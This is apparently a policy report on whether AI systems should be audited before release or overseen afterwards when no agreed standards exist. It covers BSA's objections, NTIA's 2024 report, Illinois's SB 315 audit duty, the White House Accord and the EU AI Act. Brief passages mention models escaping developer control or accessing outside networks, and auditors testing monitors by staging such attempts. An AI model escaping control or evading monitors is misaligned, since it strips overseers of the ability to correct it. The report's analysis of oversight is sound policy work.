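# Reviewing AI Systems Before Release or Overseeing Them Afterwards When Standards Are Missing

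## The two approaches and the dispute over missing standards

Governments can try to prevent harm from AI systems before or after the systems are released. In ex ante review, someone examines a system, or the company that built it, before the system goes on sale or into use. In ex post oversight, a regulator monitors the system once it is in use, investigates complaints, orders corrections and imposes penalties. Many older products get both. A drug regulator, for instance, approves a medicine and then collects reports of side effects for as long as doctors prescribe it. The right mix for AI is still in dispute, and in the United States much of the dispute has been about the objection that outside reviewers don't yet have agreed standards for judging an AI system.

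Under ex ante review, for example, the developer of a chatbot that gives the public medical advice might submit it to a reviewer some weeks before launch. The reviewer asks it a few thousand questions, on topics such as chest pain, drug doses and fever in children, and has doctors grade the answers. The reviewer also reads the developer's test records and checks whether the chatbot tells people with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance. A bad result can delay the launch before any patient has relied on the advice, but the reviewer finds only the problems that the test questions happen to reveal.

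Under ex post oversight, the chatbot launches first and the evidence comes from its users. For example, a hospital reports that a patient took a double dose on the chatbot's advice. A regulator then demands the conversation logs, orders a correction and perhaps fines the company, and the patient may sue. This evidence shows how the system behaves with real people, which no test can fully reproduce, but some of it exists only because someone was harmed.

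### When, who and how much

The debate over AI audits often merges three questions: when scrutiny happens, who carries it out, and how far it scales with risk. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a chatbot's developer, a government agency, or a third party (a reviewer that is neither the developer nor a customer) can test the chatbot before launch, and any of them can review its logs a year later.

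Risk-based oversight applies more scrutiny where harm is more likely or more severe, so a chatbot that suggests drug doses gets more than one that books appointments. In American policy papers, the term often appears beside calls for lighter rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for a "transparent, voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder process" in *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), its reply to a federal consultation. Risk-based oversight can also take place before release. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they meet the law before selling them.

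### What reviewers look for, and the tools they use

Most participants in the American debate describe the goal as "trustworthy" AI, a term taken from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. These can conflict. Removing patients' details from the chatbot's training data protects their privacy, but it may also make the advice worse for people with rare conditions. A reviewer therefore has to measure several things, and no single score is enough to judge whether a system is trustworthy.

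A criterion is whatever a reviewer compares the evidence with to reach a verdict, such as a statute, a panel of doctors, or the developer's own advertising. A standard is a published, agreed criterion or method that different reviewers can apply in the same way. Review tools differ in how much they depend on criteria and standards.

| Tool | What it is | For the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test that measures what a system does, with or without a pass mark | The share of 2,000 test questions that draw a dangerous answer |
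| Audit | A review that compares evidence with a stated criterion and reports whether the system or company meets it | A finding that the chatbot does, or does not, refer emergencies as often as its developer advertises |
| Certification | A formal statement, usually after an audit, that a product or organisation meets a standard | A certificate that the developer's risk management follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for running an AI programme |
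| Impact assessment | A developer's or user's own written analysis of a system's risks and of the steps taken against them | A file that names wrong doses as a risk and describes the filter meant to catch them |
| Conformity assessment | The EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale | The developer's proof, before selling in Europe, that the chatbot meets the rules for its risk class |

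### The case against audits without standards

The dispute took its present form in April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) concerned measures that provide assurance, NTIA's term for giving outsiders "reliable evidence" that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe.

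One reply came from BSA, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. BSA argues in its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* that auditors lack "sufficient measurable standards to audit against" because work on AI standards is at an early stage. Two auditors of the same product may then use different benchmarks, so nobody can compare their results. A company can also choose the auditor whose methods and scope suit it best, which makes the audit even less reliable. BSA adds that no professional body polices AI auditors' ethics, and that an audit exposes trade secrets and personal data to an outsider. In the chatbot's case, that could include patients' conversations.

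BSA instead proposed that federal law require impact assessments only for high-risk uses. Companies would complete one before launch and another every year, and would update it when a system's purpose or type of input data changed materially. The assessments would stay confidential, because BSA thought staff would look less hard for faults if they expected publication. A company could announce that it had done an assessment, and regulators could request the document during an investigation.

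Aaron Cooper, BSA's senior vice president of global policy, made the argument in October 2024: "Until there's a standard to audit against, an audit wouldn't have any meaning" (Ng, 2024, *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*). He added that companies could already do impact assessments.

The association's fuller statement, *Enhancing AI Accountability* by BSA policy director Shaundra Watson, compares AI with finance. Auditors of American public companies check accounts against generally accepted accounting standards. They must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. AI auditing has no system this elaborate. Watson argues that it also has few people able to understand complex systems, while a developer's own staff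 may already know the product well. A published standard would therefore meet only part of BSA's objection. Watson concludes that lawmakers should not mandate outside audits until consensus-based international standards exist, and that even then they should weigh the effect on small firms and the supply of data and computing power.

BSA recommends impact assessments partly because they need no technical standard, and it quotes with approval a report that calls them practical for that reason. But if a developer can usefully judge its own chatbot without a standard, it is not obvious why an outsider reading the same evidence could learn nothing. BSA's partial answer is that an assessment exists to change what happens inside a company, whereas an audit gives a verdict to people outside it, who need to know what the verdict means. That answer no longer holds once a regulator requests the assessment,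 because an outsider then has to decide whether the company did enough and needs something to compare it with.

Many other respondents to the consultation also objected. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the report that followed, collects the objections in its notes. HRPA, an association of personnel executives, wrote that "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for testing bias did not yet exist and opposed any audit requirement in employment for the time being. TechNet, a technology lobby, called mandatory audits premature, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had "strong apprehensions" and wrote that audits and assessments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to push start-ups into mergers or out of the market. It cited no source for the figure, which covers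 internal assessments as well as outside audits. The Certification Working Group, another respondent, considered the costs modest compared with what companies spend developing the systems.

AI developers disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. NTIA's notes list Anthropic among those recommending mandatory "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults, for the most capable general models. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough, at least for testing before release and a few other matters.

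### The case for not waiting

Labour and consumer groups criticised self-assessment. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told NTIA that voluntary evaluations were not enough. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC distrusted any regime that depends on voluntary compliance or hands key steps to industry. The commenter Farley argued that markets, if they affect audits at all, probably reward lax ones, so government has to protect auditors' independence.

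Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, made the most detailed version of this case. Schwartz and Brookman (2023), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, wanted independent third parties to test high-risk AI. They called it "wholly insufficient" to check that a company has "merely thought about various harms", because companies often recognise a harm and do nothing about it. Their example was Facebook, where internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen showed that the company had failed to act on several harms it knew about. They argued that the more a firm's revenue depends on a harmful practice, the less a risk assessment will change the firm's behaviour.

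Two of their details bear directly on BSA's plan. NIST already ran a public test of facial recognition software for accuracy and bias, but participation was voluntary, and for years leading vendors such as Amazon and Clearview AI declined to submit their algorithms. A common method therefore did not ensure scrutiny. Under BSA's plan, regulators would request impact assessments after something went wrong, so their staffing would limit how much they could investigate. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, employed fewer people in 2023 than in 1979.

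Schwartz and Brookman nevertheless concede much of BSA's argument. They want audits tied to "clear legal standards" and acknowledge that even well-funded audits can fail to change behaviour when the standards are vague or the scope is too large. They disagree with BSA about how to fix this. Consumer Reports would have lawmakers write the requirements and compel the tests, while BSA would wait for international standards bodies.

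### What NTIA decided

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organisations, and published its conclusions in March 2024. It accepted the industry's description of the problem. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) calls the "current dearth of consensus technical standards" a barrier to assurance, and its *Independent Evaluations* concedes that companies' internal evaluations are for now "more mature and robust" than independent ones. BSA has quoted both passages to support its position.

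The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written principally by Ellen Goodman (2024), still advises federal agencies to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed". For some systems, that would mean scrutiny both before release and continuously afterwards. The medical chatbot would be an obvious candidate, since the report ties high risk to rights and safety in the setting where people use a system.

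NTIA gave two main reasons for requiring evaluations without waiting for standards. It said that required evaluations help check false claims and risky systems, and that they give the industry a reason to develop better evaluation methods. BSA wanted standards first and requirements later, whereas NTIA expected the requirement to help produce the methods. NTIA also recommended that the government fund some of the groundwork, including test datasets, computing power, trained staff and international standards work. It thought the costs were manageable and listed ways to reduce them, including a shared board for developing audit standards and "structured transparency", which lets auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining the data.

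Another reason is how NTIA defined assurance. According to Goodman, it should let outsiders judge whether the claims made about a system have been substantiated, whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthiness, or both. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* makes the same distinction between verifying claims and measuring against external benchmarks. If a developer advertises that its chatbot spots 95 per cent of emergencies, a reviewer can test that figure without an industry standard, provided the two agree on what counts as an emergency. But it is hard to judge whether 95 per cent is good enough without a standard, or at least somebody's decision about what rate is acceptable.

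In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, disagreed with the recommendation, arguing that American firms should hire AI engineers rather than auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster.

The two programmes differ less over timing than the dispute suggests. BSA wants high-risk uses reviewed before launch and every year afterwards, and NTIA wants the same for some systems. They differ mainly over who does the review and whether anyone outside the company sees the results before something goes wrong.

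### BSA's position since 2024

BSA has continued to oppose mandatory audits. In August 2025, BSA (2025) asked California's legislature to require risk management programmes and impact assessments "instead of third-party audits" in one bill, and in the same week it opposed a second bill, on AI auditors. BSA's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) repeats that the field lacks standards, rules for auditors and resources. It adds the objection that California would bypass the international bodies responsible for standards if it wrote its own. The letter notes that one international committee had already published more than 20 AI-related standards. BSA evidently did not think these were sufficient, but it did not say how many, or which, would be.

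BSA's tone on testing has softened. In May 2026 BSA (2026) welcomed the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, in evaluating the most advanced ("frontier") models, with companies taking part voluntarily. Two months later BSA (2026) sent a Senate committee seven priorities for AI legislation that mention neither audits nor impact assessments. In the letter, BSA opposes routine reporting to regulators and proposes instead that regulators request documents where a violation may have occurred. It also proposes that a "capabilities-based evaluation" help decide which frontier models the law covers. This proposal fits poorly with the 2024 slogan, because it would attach legal consequences to a test when testing methods are far from settled.

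Other associations have used the original argument against Illinois's 2026 law, which requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. NetChoice, an internet trade group, wrote in its *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026), "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist." CCIA, an association of communications and technology firms, called the audits premature in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) and preferred Virginia's course of first studying whether a workable verification system is feasible. OpenAI, by then a BSA member, endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

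People outside industry lobbies share this worry. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, criticises a blueprint for federal rules, arguing that its third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor asks for rules for auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones.

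### The argument in premises

Taken together, the papers from BSA and its allies base the case against mandatory outside audits on six premises, which this report tests in the sections named in brackets.

1. An audit's verdict has meaning only if the auditor applies a standard. (*What reviewers judge against when no standard exists*)
2. Adequate standards for AI do not exist yet, and the law should wait until standards bodies supply them. (*The European Union's link between standards and conformity assessment*)
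3. Without standards, tests of an AI system before release do not give reliable, repeatable results. (*What testing before release can establish*)
4. Too few competent auditors exist, nobody supervises them, and companies will choose the lenient ones. (*Who the reviewers are and who pays them*)
5. Meanwhile, companies' own impact assessments, together with regulators who can investigate, protect the public well enough. (*Monitoring and incident reporting after release* and *Enforcement and liability without an agreed standard*)
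6. Mandatory outside review would cost more than the harm it prevents. (*Evidence from hiring software and medical devices* and *When review before release is worth its cost*)

Cooper's sentence contains only the first premise and part of the second, and it relies on two senses of "standard". If the word means any criterion, the first premise is true almost by definition, but the second is false, since statutes, published claims and doctors' judgements are all available. If it means a published and agreed method, the second premise is largely right, as NTIA conceded, but the first is disputed. Even if both premises hold, they show only that outsiders would learn little from an audit today. They give no reason to rely on companies' own assessments in the meantime. BSA needs the fifth premise for that, the one the unions and consumer groups attacked.

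## What reviewers judge against when no standard exists

BSA's first premise is that an audit means nothing without a standard. This is hard to assess as a single claim, because an auditor makes several decisions between accepting a job and signing a report, and a missing standard affects some of them a great deal and others hardly at all.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot hires an outside auditor before launch. They first agree on the audit's scope: which version, languages and uses it will cover, and whether it will examine the company's procedures as well as the product. A narrow scope can produce a clean report on a dangerous product. If the auditor tests only in English, the audit will miss that the chatbot gets doses wrong in Spanish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake such a limited finding for an endorsement of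 the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

The auditor then settles on a criterion (say, that the chatbot recognises 95 per cent of emergencies) and gathers evidence from tests, records and interviews. Comparing the evidence with the criterion usually takes judgement. If the chatbot scores 94.6 per cent, the auditor must decide whether the shortfall is real or due to the particular questions sampled, and whether it is material, meaning large enough to change a reader's decision. The auditor then signs an opinion, which can be firm ("the chatbot meets the criterion") or weaker ("we found nothing to suggest that it does not").

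People who say that AI has no standards may have any of four things in mind.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | Where an auditor needs it | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | How good is good enough | Criterion, comparison | Very little; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate |
| Measurement method | How to test so that a second tester would get the same result | Evidence, comparison | Many benchmarks but little agreement on them; NIST has been drafting a general testing standard |
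| Rules for conducting audits | How to set the scope, how much evidence to collect, what to report | Scope, evidence, opinion | Accountants' general rules for assurance work; ISO/IEC 42006 for audits of AI management systems |
| Rules for auditors' competence | Who may do the work and sign the report | Every step | ISO/IEC 42006 again; no generally recognised licence for people who test models |

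NIST's testing standard is at an early stage. In July 2025 the agency released an outline for comment, as part of a pilot project in which it writes "zero drafts" for standards bodies to finish. The outline covers how to plan, run and document tests, so an auditor could not use even a finished version to decide how many missed strokes are too many.

Technical work alone cannot set a pass mark, because a pass mark is a decision about how much risk the public should bear and in return for what. A standards committee has no special authority to make that decision. A legislature, a regulator or a medical college could make it just as well, and perhaps sooner. The European Union has asked its standards bodies to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems, but most of the American argument for waiting depends on the assumption that committees will eventually make a decision that is only partly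 theirs.

The accounting profession, which BSA holds up as the model, does not accept the first premise either. Under the attestation rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an accountant can report on almost any subject if the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers. Suitable criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A published industry standard usually qualifies, and a contract, a regulation or a company's own written policy can too. A promise to "act responsibly" would not qualify, because two competent accountants could disagree about whether the same conduct fulfilled it.

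### What a certified management system shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that an outside body can certify a company against. To get the certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for this one type of certification audit, including how certification bodies must conduct it and what their auditors need to know.

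The certificate is weak evidence of how a product behaves, because the company decides which parts of its business to include and how much risk to accept. The auditor checks, usually from a sample of records, that the company assessed its risks and followed its own plan for dealing with them. Suppose the chatbot's developer decides that missing one emergency in twenty is tolerable, writes this down, has a director approve it and reviews the decision every year. The developer would get the same certificate as a competitor that tolerates one miss in two hundred.

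Evidence about procedures can still reveal problems that product tests miss. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can judge an opaque model from the finished product alone, partly because an attacker can corrupt the training data without leaving a visible sign in the model. They point to medicines and nuclear power, where regulators oversee the whole process of design and production. But drug companies must also run clinical trials of the drug itself, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires no comparable test of an AI system.

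Some auditors have begun to combine the two. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the body behind AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. The offering pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as data security, with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Desai thinks this is promising but adds that better methods won't make up for an assessor's lack of expertise or independence.

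### Four substitutes for a standard

Without an agreed pass mark, a reviewer can still judge a system against the developer's own commitments, the law, the reviewer's own criteria, or other systems. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the auditor gives the medical chatbot 500 written descriptions of emergencies. The chatbot tells the user to call an ambulance in 480 of them, or 96 per cent. It misses 12 of the 60 strokes and 8 of the other 440 emergencies.

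**The developer's commitments.** The chatbot narrowly passes against the advertised 95 per cent. The sampling error with 500 cases is nearly two percentage points either way, so a strict auditor might want more cases before signing. This kind of audit exposes false advertising and broken promises, and the developer can hardly call its own criterion unfair. But the developer promised nothing about strokes in particular, so the 12 misses don't affect the verdict.

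Reviewers can judge a system against the law. A state statute might require health chatbots to tell users that they are chatbots, not doctors, and to take "reasonable steps" to direct people in an emergency to human help. A chatbot that carries the notice in every conversation meets the first duty. For the second, the auditor can list the steps that the developer took, but should report compliance as undetermined. Nobody has yet decided whether directing people to help in 96 per cent of emergencies is reasonable, and a court may not decide until after someone has died. Statutory criteria have the advantages that elected representatives chose them and that they bind every developer alike. But legislators often use general words because they expect the technology to change, and more general wording leaves more of the decision to the auditor.

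**The auditor's own criteria.** The auditor convenes five emergency doctors, who decide before seeing any results that the chatbot should recognise at least 95 per cent of cases of each of the three most urgent conditions (stroke, heart attack and sepsis). The chatbot recognises only 80 per cent of strokes, so it fails. Of the four approaches, this one is the most likely to reveal a danger that neither the developer nor the legislature had considered. It is also the most exposed to BSA's objection about companies shopping for a lenient auditor, because another panel might have settled for 75 per cent. Auditors can limit this problem by publishing their criteria before the test, so that outsiders can object to any that are too lenient.

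Government reviewers can also judge against unpublished criteria. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*, federal officials spent eight weeks on a framework for frontier models, apparently without publishing criteria or setting timelines. In that time, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks to organisations chosen on undisclosed grounds. Developers cannot prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated different developers alike.

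**Other systems.** The auditor puts the same 500 cases to three rival chatbots, which recognise 88, 91 and 93 per cent, making the developer's product the best on the market. The auditor then tries a telephone advice line staffed by nurses, who recognise 98 per cent, and the product looks mediocre by comparison. Ranking requires a common test but no pass mark, so reviewers can do it early on, and it gives some idea of what is achievable. However, the verdict depends on the comparison chosen, and a product can rank first and still be poor if its rivals are worse.

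The same test results therefore support a pass, a partial answer, a fail, and a ranking that depends on what else is ranked. Anyone who hears only that the chatbot "passed an independent audit" learns almost nothing, so Cooper was right to that extent. But a hospital can act on a report that the chatbot "recognised 96 per cent of emergencies, as advertised, but only 80 per cent of strokes", even without an industry standard. BSA is still right that nobody can compare different auditors' verdicts, but this matters more to a regulator who wants to rank twenty developers than to a buyer who can read the report.

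### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has based a legal duty on the first two substitutes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

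The audit centres on a "frontier AI framework", which each large developer must write and publish to describe how it handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or from a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, which the developer sets itself. Other topics include the safeguards the developer applies once a model reaches those thresholds, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside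 the company.

The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework, so its promises become legal duties. Suppose a framework commits the company to adding safeguards before it releases any model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The auditor can check whether staff ran the tests, whether the results reached the manager responsible, whether the safeguards were working on launch day, and whether the published summary matches the full results. The auditor can do all of this without judging whether "real help" is the right threshold.

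The auditor gets access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and describe the methods and information used. A lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

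Lawyers describe the audit's scope more broadly than the Act's text seems to allow. Levi and colleagues write that the audit covers the developer's obligations under the Act, and Cooley (2026), another law firm, says the same. The text refers only to "this Section", which contains the framework, the public reports on new models and a ban on misleading statements about risk. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a different section. Yet a later clause, on when compliance with federal rules can stand in for compliance with the Act, is written as if the Illinois audit also covers incident reporting. Auditors will have to settle whether it does before they can agree a scope.

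The audit is also yearly and not tied to any release, so a developer could launch two or three models between audits. A bad report does not in itself stop a launch, but it gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit.

### The objection that the profession does not exist

Opponents criticised the bill's lack of standards while it was still in committee. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that on 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that it would not stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then added amendments on who could audit and what the audit should include. A week later, Ninia Linero of TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails".

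The enacted text answers Curran better than it answers Linero. An auditor must now have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit itself must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the Act does not define. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules for auditing financial statements, which cover planning, evidence and reporting and have nothing to do with AI. The Act therefore either imports those rules or refers to accepted practice for auditing AI developers, which has barely begun to form. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, puts the objection most bluntly,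 writing that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

Supporters reply that the auditor's task is more modest than this implies. Scott Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that backed the bill. He said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies currently "grade their own homework" and that the auditor would check whether they keep their safety commitments. Wisor said people broadly expected the companies to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms, and thought they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi.

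For most of the audit, Wisor's reply is convincing. Accountants routinely answer questions like whether a company ran the tests it promised on the date it promised, and their rules on evidence and conflicts of interest carry over with little change. But few organisations have both the Big Four's knowledge of auditing and the research groups' knowledge of the models, and Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The Act appears to let an accounting firm fill the gap by contracting model testers.

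But the auditor still has to make some judgements of substance. The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material", so each auditor will have to decide how many missed tests amount to a failure. The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To decide whether a developer misled the public by calling a model safe, an auditor has to form some opinion of how safe it is, which is the kind of subjective determination that worried Linero.

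The Act leaves room for standards that arrive later. One of the ten topics in the framework is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Once NIST or an international committee finishes a usable test method, a developer will have to explain publicly how it deals with that method, and the auditor can check the explanation. The legislature won't have to amend the Act for this to happen.

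### The incentive to promise less

Auditing companies against their own promises puts those that make precise promises at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each release six models in a year. The first promises that outside biologists will test every model for at least four weeks before release. It keeps the promise for five models but cuts the sixth test to two weeks, so the auditor reports a deviation. The second promises to "consult external experts where appropriate". It does so once, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. The more careful company gets the worse report, so its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording for next year.

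Illinois offers only partial protection. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, and a vague description may well satisfy that. The developer may also weaken a commitment at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists, customers and competitors can at least see the change. Where the auditor finds deviations, it must recommend improvements, but only to the company's processes for complying with the Act. An auditor who thinks the promises are too weak therefore has no clear duty to say so.

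Auditors could counter the incentive by listing, in every report, the commitments that are too vague to test. In the example, they would report that they could not audit the second developer's pledge on outside experts, which is more embarrassing than a missed deadline. A legislature could go further and require minimum commitments by law, such as outside testing before every major release. It would then have to decide what the minimum should be, and audits against companies' own frameworks are attractive largely because they postpone that decision.

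### The White House Accord

The federal government has a voluntary version of the same idea. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

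- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- a committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of them

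The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the first dates, which came in December after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

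The companies will hire auditors a month before they must finish writing the standards the auditors will apply, which reverses the order BSA asked for. An auditor hired early can plan the work and warn a company that a draft control is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the controls will later judge its own work, which Desai gives as an example of when to question a firm's objectivity. The Accord does not prohibit this. According to Desai, it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

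On paper, the Accord requires more of an auditor than Illinois does in one respect, because the auditor must judge whether the controls work. A company could follow its written procedure perfectly and still fail to notice a model breaking into an outside network. An auditor can test this directly by staging such an attempt and seeing whether the monitors catch it. But the Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas in Illinois the public will see at least a redacted report. Each company also writes its own minimum standards under the Accord, so it again has an incentive to promise little, and no attorney general enforces what it does promise.

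### When fixed standards do harm

Manheim and colleagues question the assumption, shared by BSA and NTIA, that agreed standards are desirable. They argue that fixed standards for AI audits can do damage because several bodies will write inconsistent documents, nobody will know which one applies to a given system, and each will be out of date soon after it appears. A company can then use an audit against an outdated standard to look safer than it is, a practice called "safety washing".

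The main example is ChatGPT. In less than a year, OpenAI replaced its underlying model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and then added the ability to read and generate images. A standard written for the first version would have missed most of what the product could do by the end of 2023. Auditors can also miss new capabilities when the model stays the same. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Until then, people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. Similarly, a model that writes code may pose no biological risk today but some risk next year if other people build better tools for designing organisms.

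These examples are good evidence against fixed tests and pass marks, but much weaker evidence against rules on how auditors behave. An auditor's duty to disclose conflicts of interest, or to state what the audit left out, does not go out of date when a chatbot gains the ability to read images. The paper also calls standards "actively harmful" without documenting a case of an AI audit standard causing harm, so its argument is better read as a prediction. It suggests that governments could safely fix the rules for conduct and competence early, as long as someone keeps revising the tests.

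Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would develop audit methods and update them as the technology changes. They model it on bodies such as accounting standards boards, the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The board would promote audits of the whole development process, from data collection to monitoring after release. It would also encourage auditors to examine a company's safety culture, as US aviation regulators do when they assess how employees perceive it. Developers, auditors and governments would have a say in the methods, along with people harmed by AI systems, whom standards committees rarely include.

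The proposal meets part of BSA's complaint, since the accounting system that BSA admires depends on standing boards rather than a finished rulebook. It also carries risks. The paper points to the regulation of medicines, where industry has sometimes captured the people writing the rules and national regulators have imposed costly, conflicting requirements. A board would also need legal backing. American companies follow the accounting board's standards because the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises them, and without similar recognition an AI board would only add another voluntary document to those that already exist.

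So far neither American scheme has such a body. Under the Accord, the companies to be audited are to meet and work out standards among themselves. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will recommend any updates to the Act in a yearly report. The first report is due by January 2029, a year after the audit requirement takes effect.

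## The European Union's link between standards and conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and relies on standards bodies to make those requirements testable. For one group of these systems, the Act requires outside review when no standard exists, whereas BSA treats a missing standard as a reason to do without outside review.

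### From a general requirement to a CE mark

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk on either of two grounds. The first is that the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers. The medical chatbot would probably qualify on this ground if its developer sold it as a diagnostic tool. The second is that the system serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

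Most high-risk systems must meet the same requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. These requirements are worded generally. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure or test.

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry into AI standards. For AI, the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The two bodies had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. When they finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

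The citation gives the standard its legal effect. A developer that follows a cited standard receives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer that measures accuracy in its own way must persuade the authorities that its method and result are "appropriate".

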